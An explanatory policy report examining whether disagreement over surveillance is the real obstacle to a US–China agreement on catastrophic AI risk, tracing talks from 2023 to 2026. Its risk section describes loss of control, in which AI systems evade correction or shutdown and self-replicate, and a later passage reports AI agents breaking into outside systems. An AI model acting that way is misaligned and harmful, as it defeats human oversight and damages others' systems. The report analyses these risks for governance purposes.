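# Is disagreement over surveillance the real obstacle to a US–China agreement on catastrophic AI risk?

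## What is the surveillance dispute, and what kind of AI agreement is in question?

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their governments held a first official meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and returned to the subject in 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times. In September 2026 they agreed on bilateral talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. It is unclear whether such talks can lead to an agreement that prevents the worst harms, partly because the two governments disagree about state surveillance. Washington condemns China's surveillance of its own population, above all in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Beijing rejects the criticism as interference. Some proposals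 for international AI rules would ban both mass surveillance and catastrophic uses of AI in the same text, so a dispute over surveillance could delay an agreement on catastrophic risk. Other possible obstacles have nothing to do with surveillance. Neither side can easily check what the other is building, each fears falling behind, Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the two governments have little trust in each other.

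### Catastrophic AI risk

Here, a catastrophic AI agreement means an agreement between the US and China to prevent very large harms from AI. Three cases cover most of what people have in mind.

The case furthest from ordinary experience is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal its operators did not intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Modern systems acquire their behaviour in training rather than having it written line by line, and nobody can tell in advance what a system will do in an unfamiliar situation. If it can also operate computers, it might copy itself onto machines that its developer does not run, and shutting down the original would not stop the copies. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, seeks agreement on "red lines", meaning AI behaviours or uses that the parties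 agree must never occur. For loss of control, its organisers give the examples of forbidding systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down once they lose control of them. The organisers also cite forecasts, collected for a 2024 safety evaluation at Google DeepMind, whose median date for AI that can replicate and spread on the internet by itself is 2027. These forecasts concern when AI will have that ability, and a system that has it may never use it.

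A person who wants to do harm could carry out an AI-assisted attack even if the AI stays under human control. Making a biological weapon takes practical skill at every step, and a model that can diagnose failed experiments might let someone without the usual training get further. In cyberattacks, the worry is that AI systems could find and exploit "zero-days", software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, faster than defenders can repair them. According to the campaign's summary of the companies' own 2025 assessments, leading AI companies rated the biological misuse risk of their newest models between medium (Anthropic) and high (OpenAI).

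The nuclear case is the oldest. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A launch system that acted on such a warning automatically would have had no person to question it. AI could also influence launch decisions less directly, by sorting sensor data or recommending a response to a commander who has minutes to decide.

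In all three cases the damage can cross borders, which is the usual argument for why rivals might cooperate. Surveillance mostly harms people inside the state that carries it out, so a rival government can deplore it without being exposed to it.

### Four levels of commitment

"Agreement" can refer to a range of promises, which can be sorted into four levels, each requiring more of the parties than the one before.

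1. A shared statement of principle. The governments declare the same aim and owe each other nothing specific. In 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
2. A channel for reporting incidents. Each side promises to tell the other when something goes wrong. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union undertook to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.
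3. An agreed ban on certain acts. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its parties to develop or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectorate, so each party depends on the others' word and on its own intelligence services.
4. Verified limits on development. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 has inspectors as well as a ban, and they have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. An AI counterpart might cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a model and let the other side check. No two governments have concluded one.

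Two governments that completely distrust each other can still issue a joint statement. They will hesitate to agree to a ban, and verified limits require some form of inspection. An obstacle can therefore matter a great deal for verified limits (level 4) and hardly at all for a joint statement (level 1).

### What the two governments say about surveillance

Mass surveillance is the collection and analysis of data about a whole population or group, without grounds for suspecting the individuals in it. AI makes this possible on a larger scale. Cameras and phones produce far more material than police officers could look at, but software that recognises faces or flags unusual behaviour lets them use the recordings to track people. Social scoring is the rating of people by their conduct or personal traits, which leads to them being treated badly in an unrelated part of life, or out of proportion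 to what they did. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring in roughly that sense. No legal definition of either term binds both the United States and China.

The US State Department set out Washington's official complaint in the China report of its *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*. The report described "a vast array of surveillance technology specifically designed to target and track Uyghurs", and a database in Xinjiang that followed residents' movements, their use of mobile apps, and even how much electricity and petrol they consumed. It made these claims as part of a larger accusation that genocide and crimes against humanity occurred in Xinjiang during the year and that the government had detained more than a million people there since 2017. Washington had already acted on this complaint in October 2019, when the Commerce Department blacklisted Chinese technology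 firms for their part in a campaign of repression that included "high-technology surveillance", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech champions denounce US blacklisting*.

How hard Washington presses the point today is less clear. In October 2026 The Tribune's *US State Department report keeps China in Tier 3* described a new trafficking report in which the department still cited arbitrary detention in Xinjiang. But the China scholar Yaqiu Wang, in the *Statement of Yaqiu Wang* (2026) given to a hearing led by Democratic members of Congress, argued that Washington had "pulled back from human rights advocacy". Wang has a stake in the matter, since she used to work at Freedom House, which by her account lost more than 80 per cent of its programmes to the funding cuts. Her claim about the cuts and the State Department's continued criticism can both be true, because a government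 can keep criticising abuses in its reports while spending very little on opposing them.

Beijing's answer rests first on sovereignty. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes the use of AI to intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". It says all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", have an equal right to develop and use AI. It does not use the word "surveillance", but it opposes the illegal collection of personal information, wording that leaves each state to decide what its own law allows. This was still the official line in August 2026, when the ministry named the Initiative among those that had "pointed the way" for an international response to AI. Officials have been blunter about Xinjiang. Xinhua's *Xinjiang*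 (2020) carried a spokesperson's statement that the region's affairs are purely internal and "brook no interference".

China also defends its surveillance on grounds of public security. *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang* (2019), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, calls terrorism a grave abuse of human rights and gives top priority to preventing it. On this view, cameras protect rights. According to a Chinese rebuttal that China Daily published in July 2020, the cameras in Xinjiang were also lawful, targeted no ethnic group, and were modest compared with what Britain and the United States had installed. The comparison with New York's police cameras fairly shows that other states watch their streets, but it does not answer the State Department's central charge that the system in Xinjiang singles out an ethnic group.

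China has already accepted wording against the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, so the dispute is not simply between a state that wants a ban and one that refuses it. According to UNESCO, its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which opposes both uses, by acclamation in November 2021. VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* named China among them. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and took no part. Accepting this wording at level 1 commits Beijing to little. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) stressed that states apply the text voluntarily and that some of them were known to carry out such surveillance.

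Western governments limit how far AI rules bind their own security services. The EU's AI Act does not cover national security. When the Council of Europe, a human-rights body of 46 states, was drafting the first binding AI treaty, Amnesty International (2024) urged it to ban social scoring and public facial recognition outright. The final treaty has no such ban and lets its parties exempt activities that protect their national security. In the United States, the AI company Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million Pentagon contract.

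### Bundling and separating

The surveillance dispute that matters for an agreement is over whether, and how far, international rules should forbid states to use AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. Proposals to write such a ban into AI rules come largely from campaigners, scholars and UN bodies. Washington's complaint is about Chinese conduct, and its human-rights reports contain no treaty proposals.

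Bundling means putting such a ban into one text with the rules on catastrophic risk. The Global Call illustrates this with its examples of possible red lines, which include a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance, a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to AI, and lines on weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and the ability to shut a system down. The organisers say the campaign endorses no specific line, and they describe red lines in general as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. Their evidence of agreement on surveillance is the UNESCO vote, which is weak support for a binding ban. Prominent Chinese figures still signed the call, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University. The text they signed mentions "systematic human rights violations" among the dangers, but the surveillance example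 appears only in the accompanying questions and answers.

The Future Society, one of the two organisations that manage the campaign, convened an expert meeting that produced a second bundled agenda. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) has chapters on loss of control, cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, military escalation, and human rights and justice. However, the Global Call's organisers report that six risk areas came up independently at every one of their workshops: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Surveillance is not among them. The officials and experts who chose to attend are not a representative sample of governments, but even this sympathetic group did not all converge on surveillance.

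Separating means leaving surveillance out of the catastrophic-risk text, or moving it to another forum such as UNESCO. The clearest example comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, which produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing in 2024. The statement deals with catastrophic risks "from misuse and loss of control". Its red lines cover self-replication, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception, but not what a state does to its own citizens.

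### What counts as a real obstacle

Two governments can disagree bitterly about something that does not affect whether they sign an agreement. In this report, a real obstacle is one whose removal alone would produce an agreement or raise its level of commitment. An obstacle merely contributes if removing it alone would change nothing, but removing it along with others would achieve more than removing only the others. An obstacle is idle if removing it would make no difference, whatever happened to the others.

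Suppose two coastal states share a fishery and have so far agreed only on a joint statement that they value fish. They disagree about whether inspectors may board each other's boats, how to divide the catch, and what the treaty should call the sea between them, which each country knows by a different name. The diplomats start with the name because it causes the most heated arguments, and after a year they reach a compromise. The states still can't agree to limit fishing, because neither will accept a limit unless it can count the other's catch.

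Now suppose the two states had settled boat inspections first. They would then have signed a ban on fishing in the spawning season, which doesn't require them to divide the catch, so inspection was a real obstacle. Settling the division of the catch first would have achieved nothing, but settling it after inspection would have brought a full annual limit, so that dispute was a contributing obstacle. The dispute over the name never prevented an agreement, because at any stage the two states could have signed a text that used a different name in each language version.

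The diplomats could not have learned from the year spent on the name alone whether that dispute was idle or merely contributing. In both cases, settling it would have produced no result. To tell the two apart, they would have needed to know what happened once the other disputes were out of the way.

The definition is also stricter than everyday usage. If the states had insisted on settling both inspection and division before signing anything, neither dispute would have been a real obstacle, because resolving one would have left the other in place. Calling surveillance *the* real obstacle to an agreement on catastrophic AI risk therefore implies that nothing else would stop the two governments from going further if the surveillance dispute were resolved.

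A dispute that doesn't block a treaty while it stays out of the text can become a real obstacle once someone writes it in. If one coastal state demanded that Article 1 use its own name for the sea, for example, the dispute over the name could hold up the spawning-season ban even after the inspectors were on board.

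## How could disagreement over surveillance block an agreement?

The dispute could block an agreement most directly if the text included a surveillance ban. The strongest version of the claim is that surveillance gets in the way even when nobody raises it in the negotiations. Washington has punished Chinese firms for their part in surveillance, and Beijing resents it. The US Senate might reject a treaty that ignores the subject. Americans who see China as a surveillance state may also refuse any limit on AI that could help China take the lead. Separating surveillance from the agreement would deal only with the ban.

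The claim has to be pieced together, because no official, negotiator or analyst appears to have named surveillance as the main obstacle to a US–China deal. Four people at the 2024 Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese side soon turned the conversation to export controls. In the same article, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, published before the September 2026 summit, listed chip controls and a dispute over "distillation", training a model on a rival's outputs, as obstacles. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, blamed a lack of trust and fierce competition. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for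 the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed to divided bureaucracies in both capitals.

*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper hosted by Sandia National Laboratories, comes closest to naming surveillance as an obstacle. It lists "fundamental differences in governance priorities" among the difficulties, a phrase that could cover surveillance but also much else. The lack of first-hand accounts is only moderate evidence against the claim that disagreement over surveillance blocks an agreement, since diplomats who have already avoided a subject have little reason to complain about it.

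### A ban in the text

A surveillance clause could block an agreement only if someone with a say in the drafting proposed a binding ban and Beijing found it unacceptable. The ban's supporters would then have to insist on keeping it, so that the rules on weapons and loss of control failed along with it.

Beijing would very probably object to a binding clause on surveillance, because it would invite foreign governments to judge how Chinese police use cameras and phone data. Beijing did accept UNESCO's wording in 2021, but that wording was voluntary.

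Beijing could also stay in the negotiations and weaken the clause, for example by limiting it to "unlawful" surveillance and letting each state decide what its law permits. That might then weaken the rest of the agreement. A national-security exemption like the one in the Council of Europe's AI treaty would satisfy the police ministries, but it would also exempt military laboratories, whose systems a catastrophic AI agreement most needs to cover. Washington might want the exemption as much as Beijing, given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over restrictions on domestic surveillance.

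Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came close to proposing a bundle of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to outsiders. Members would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and would have to reject AI-powered repression. He hoped the whole world would eventually join. On those terms, China could not take part in the coalition's arrangements on catastrophic risk without first giving up practices that its government defends as lawful policing.

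But Amodei was describing a club of like-minded states, and a few months later he proposed dealing with China separately. Other proposed agendas for the two governments also leave surveillance out. Sinocism's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which the newsletter's author Bill Bishop wrote in September 2026 with the help of an OpenAI model, covers subjects including nuclear command, biological catastrophe, the safety of the most advanced models and incident notification. Bishop includes a subject if both countries are vulnerable and neither can protect itself alone. He adds that they do not need a common political system to cooperate on such risks.

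ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* proposes a narrower rule that would require companies that make DNA to order to check each order against databases of dangerous pathogens and to screen the customer. About 34 per cent of the world's providers are in China, so buyers could easily get around a rule that applied only in the United States. The rule would place a burden on DNA companies but hardly any on AI developers, and neither government would have to give up anything it considers a core interest.

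Disagreement over surveillance could therefore block an agreement in this way only if someone chose to bring surveillance into the talks, and keeping it separate from catastrophic risk would almost completely prevent that. But Bishop's agenda includes AI-enabled crime, and the two governments disagree about what counts as a crime. If they agreed to help each other trace offenders, that could restart the dispute over surveillance.

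### Sanctions on surveillance firms

On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, a register of foreign bodies that companies need a licence to supply with American goods or technology. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek. The department said it listed them for their part in the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, and that it would refuse most licences by default.

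China's foreign ministry called the decision interference in the country's internal affairs and demanded that Washington withdraw it. Instead, the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime and Megvii in December 2021. All eight companies were still on the Entity List in 2025. A listing stays in force until a committee of officials from several US departments votes unanimously to remove it.

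These measures could block an AI agreement if Beijing made their removal a condition of cooperating and Washington refused, perhaps because lifting them would look like forgiving the abuses. Beijing has raised a demand of this kind before. In 2020 the Commerce Department listed the Chinese police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science over abuses in Xinjiang. Chinese officials complained that the listing hampered their work against fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, Washington took the institute off the list and Beijing agreed to act against exporters of the chemicals used to make the drug. The listing was not the only obstacle, since Beijing had suspended counter-narcotics talks with Washington in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

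The same episode suggests that the obstacle is fairly easy to remove. Washington lifted a sanction it had imposed over Xinjiang, and neither government had to change its position on surveillance. The 2019 listings did not prevent a trade deal either. Trump announced its outline four days after the Commerce Department announced the listings, and the two governments signed it in January 2020. But a trade deal offers both sides money, and an AI agreement might give them less reason to set a grievance aside.

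Beijing's main complaint has also shifted from the 2019 listings to the controls on advanced chips, which matter most to its AI industry. Washington introduced the chip controls in October 2022 and justified them mainly by the chips' military uses, although it also cited human-rights abuses. They would remain even if Washington lifted all the 2019 listings. Separating surveillance from catastrophic risk would affect neither the listings nor the chip controls, because both are American domestic measures that a joint text would not need to mention.

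### A vote in the Senate

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The dispute over surveillance could therefore block an agreement that both presidents wanted, if the agreement took the form of a treaty and enough senators rejected any text that left out Chinese surveillance. Negotiators who tried to separate the two issues would make this problem worse, because these senators would object more strongly the more carefully surveillance was kept out of the text.

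Concern about human rights in China crosses party lines in Congress. In December 2021 the Senate passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act without a recorded objection. The act blocks imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can show that the goods were not made with forced labour. One of its two lead sponsors, the Republican Marco Rubio, became Secretary of State in January 2025. In July 2025 the other, the Democrat Jeff Merkley, introduced further bills with Republican colleagues on Beijing's treatment of minorities and dissidents.

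None of these measures concerns an AI agreement, though, and no senator appears to have threatened to vote against such an agreement for leaving out surveillance. When senators connect AI with China, they mostly talk about rivalry. In January 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill to stop Americans from helping China develop AI, arguing that China would use the results against the United States. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which would be the first to examine a treaty. He urged senators to deny Beijing advanced chips, which he called the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap with the United States.

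The Senate also might not vote at all, because presidents conclude most international agreements without it. Neither a shared statement of principle (level 1) nor a channel for reporting incidents (level 2) needs its consent. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 as voluntary and non-binding.

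Jeremie Harris is a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which assessed catastrophic AI risk for the US government. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (October 2026), he called a treaty "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump to deal directly with Xi instead, after an AI disaster that kills large numbers of people. He thinks the difficulty then would be checking that China had really stopped, and that the technology to do so does not exist yet.

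An executive agreement would avoid the Senate, but a later president could abandon it more easily than a treaty, so Beijing might value it less. US law also requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for an arms control agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way. A verified cap on AI development (level 4) might well count. Senators could then vote on it, but human rights would not necessarily decide the result. In April 1997 the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, although the convention contains nothing on human rights and China was joining the same month. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, and one of the opponents' main arguments was that other states could cheat without being caught. If 34 senators would reject an AI treaty for that reason anyway, winning over those who object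 to surveillance would not be enough to get it approved, and their objection would be at most a contributing obstacle.

### Fear of an authoritarian winner

The argument with the widest reach does not depend on a text, a sanction or a vote. It can be set out in four premises:

1. A country that gets far ahead in AI could gain lasting power over the others.
2. China's rulers already use AI to watch and repress their own people. With better AI they could make that repression permanent, and perhaps extend it abroad.
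3. A limit on AI development could let China take the lead, because the United States would keep to it and China might not.
4. A Chinese victory would be at least as bad as the catastrophe that the limit is supposed to prevent.

If all four are true, the United States should refuse any limit that might let China win.

Amodei has defended much of this in public. In an October 2024 essay, he proposed that democracies form an "entente" to gain a clear lead in AI, partly by keeping chips from their adversaries. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he explained why he thinks AI changes the nature of repression. Today's dictatorships need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, whereas AI systems might not. A powerful enough system could also read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never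 said so openly.

He then ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the most likely to abuse such power, ahead of democratic governments and AI companies, including his own. He argued that China combines strength in AI with an autocratic government and "a high-tech surveillance state". So surveillance is a large part of why he considers a Chinese lead so dangerous. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since the chip controls he recommends hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the threat from China to argue for lighter regulation and military contracts, although it acknowledges that some who make this argument sincerely believe it.

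Some critics dispute that a government that represses its own people is therefore a danger to other countries. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, in the magazine Current Affairs, pointed out that by Amodei's own account the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. It argued that authoritarianism describes how a country is run internally and does not show that it threatens others. The article also warned that an "entente" would split the world into two armed blocs, like those of 1914. The objection about authoritarianism only partly succeeds, because Amodei separately argues that any country with a big enough lead could overpower its rivals. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, challenged that argument by asking how large the lead would have to be, how long it would have to last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination.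 He judged the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

For anyone who accepts the argument about domination, surveillance adds to the fear but is not its main cause. Trump explained his refusal to slow down in September 2026 by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", a reason that would apply equally to a democratic rival. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who oppose arms control for AI, cite China's plans for an invasion of Taiwan. They also expect Beijing to cheat, because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Party would ensure that its own members did not. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that if the United States limits its own firms, "other nations" could overtake it. All three objections would still stand if China dismantled its surveillance system. Amodei would lose one of his main reasons for singling out China, but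 he would still worry about domination.

Someone who accepts all four premises can still support some agreements. Amodei says he is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but he makes an exception for biological weapons because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". His plan for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) includes coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he set out four levels of cooperation with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei (2026) still insists in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he supports safety coordination with China as long as Washington keeps its export controls. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*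 notes that some American hawks argue similarly by citing the Cold War, when Washington signed arms control agreements with a Soviet government it thoroughly distrusted.

The fear of an authoritarian winner therefore counts most against limits on development, and even there it depends on the third premise. If each side could verify that the other was keeping to a limit, the limit would restrict China too, and people who fear a Chinese victory would have a reason to support such a limit.

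Chinese leaders also fear what Washington would do if it won the AI race. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei sketched a stronger version of his position, in which people can no longer accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. Five months later he described his coalition as a way to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. When he called for a slowdown in September, Chinese state media denounced it as a ploy to delay China's AI development. Falcucci argued in a reader's letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that it was unrealistic to expect Beijing to negotiate after being called authoritarian and "a grave danger", even if the description was accurate. Leaving surveillance out of an agreement would not help much with this, because each government could still fear what the other would do if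 it won.

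## Has surveillance been an issue in the talks the two governments have held?

The two governments have hardly mentioned surveillance in their public accounts of their AI talks. The closest they have come is an American remark from 2024 about China's "misuse" of AI. Human rights in general came up in two of President Biden's meetings with Xi, and both meetings still produced something on AI. Published accounts have not mentioned the subject since Trump returned to office, yet the agreements remain modest.

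Most of the evidence comes from readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting. The table gives the main result of each meeting and its level of commitment.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Human rights or surveillance in public accounts | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Human rights in general terms | 1 |
| California, November 2023 | Promise to hold AI talks | Biden raised Xinjiang | 1 |
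| Geneva, May 2024 | None | US complaint about China's "misuse" of AI | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Xi warned Biden not to challenge China on human rights | 1 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Promise to hold AI talks | None reported | 1 |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | None reported | 2, on paper |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken understanding on military AI | None in China's readout | 1, unwritten |

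### The Biden years

The two governments first signed a text on catastrophic AI risk at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The signatories agreed that "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries. They also agreed that human rights, privacy and data protection needed attention, but did not mention surveillance.

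China did not join the smaller group of governments that agreed on the second day to work with AI companies on testing new models. Most of the group were American allies, so political differences may have affected who took part, even though surveillance was not on the agenda.

Two weeks later Biden and Xi met in California, where they struck the bargain over fentanyl and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. According to the White House, Biden also complained about abuses in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong. Beijing agreed to the AI talks regardless, which is good evidence that American criticism over Xinjiang does not by itself stop Beijing from cooperating on AI. But Biden does not seem to have asked for any change in China's surveillance in return.

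The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who later testified to the Senate as an Anthropic executive, led the American delegation with a State Department colleague. A senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese team. The Americans wanted to discuss safety and risk management, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry.

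The US government said afterwards that its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. "Misuse" could refer to surveillance in Xinjiang, but could equally refer to cyberattacks, disinformation or military use. If the Americans did mean surveillance, they raised it as a complaint, not a proposed rule. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two governments announced no second round before Biden left office.

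In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that military AI should be developed prudently. By China's account, Xi told Biden at the same meeting that there were four matters on which the United States must not challenge China: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and its right to development. Surveillance would fall under at least two of these. The agreement on nuclear weapons did not involve any of the four.

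The Lima statement is valuable but narrow. Neither government was known to want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, so neither gave up much. The statement does not specify how much advice a commander may take from AI, and neither side can check the other's compliance.

### Beijing and Washington in 2026

AI was a minor item in the results of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. *Trump, Xi reached trade, security agreements during their summit in China* (Tekin, 2026) summarised a White House statement about trade, investment, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, and listed no result on AI or human rights. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026).

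The dialogue then took four months to begin. In July, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), officials planned to discuss the risks of powerful new models and tensions from competition. Asia Times (2026) expected the agenda to include intellectual property, which covers Washington's complaint that Chinese companies copy American models. Neither account of the agenda included surveillance.

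The first round took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a meeting on trade, three days before Xi's state visit to Washington began. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, who called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism".

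Trade and finance officials ran these talks, whereas the Geneva delegations had come from the White House, the State Department and China's foreign ministry. Trade negotiators normally deal with chips and intellectual property but not surveillance, so it was unlikely to come up. The two governments may have chosen this channel simply because it was the one that worked best between them.

Each government published a list of results at the end of the visit, and the passages on AI are almost identical. The White House said in its fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), that the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same phrase with "AI" in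 place of "SI". Both texts provide for a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

The two governments' accounts differ on two points. The White House promised another exchange "by" November, the Chinese ministry "in" November. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list does not mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. In a reply reported in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the wording Washington had chosen, and the governments got round the problem by each using its own term.

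None of the eight items on the Chinese list concerns surveillance or human rights. They deal with trade, drugs, Iran, the Second World War and two pandas for a zoo in Atlanta, among other things. Press accounts of the American fact sheet do not appear to mention either subject, though they quote only parts of it.

The incident channel barely moves the two governments from level 1 to level 2. Neither passage on AI requires a government to report anything. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow went further by requiring each side to notify the other of certain nuclear incidents.

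Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff would have to run the system. He suggested that they might notify each other when an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer by itself, breaks into websites in the other country. Something close to this had already happened. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal.

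Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a threshold based on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Police use of AI to track a country's own residents would not count as an incident under any of these proposals, so a channel built on them would not have to deal with surveillance. Triolo saw a risk in the handling of sensitive information, because each government would have to trust the other with details of what had gone wrong. He thought the channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how well it protected those details.

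American officials' statements around the summit suggest why the result went no further. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Afterwards, in remarks that Al Bayan also reported, he said that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that the two sides had not spent much time on the subject. Stan's (2026) *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

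Trump and Kratsios objected to restrictions on American AI and to international control of it. Those objections would apply as much to a United Nations ban on AI-assisted bioweapons as to a ban on surveillance. Xi spoke in Washington of keeping AI "always under human control", but the Chinese list contains no proposal for doing so.

### Shenzhen

The presidents met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had described a fairly substantial agenda for the AI dialogue. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

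It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November round, and Bessent did not describe one in the remarks Reuters reported after his return. The Korea Times had taken the September wording to mean the presidents' meeting itself, in which case the round may have been only what Trump and Xi said about AI among many other subjects. Officials may also have met without announcing it, or the round may have been postponed.

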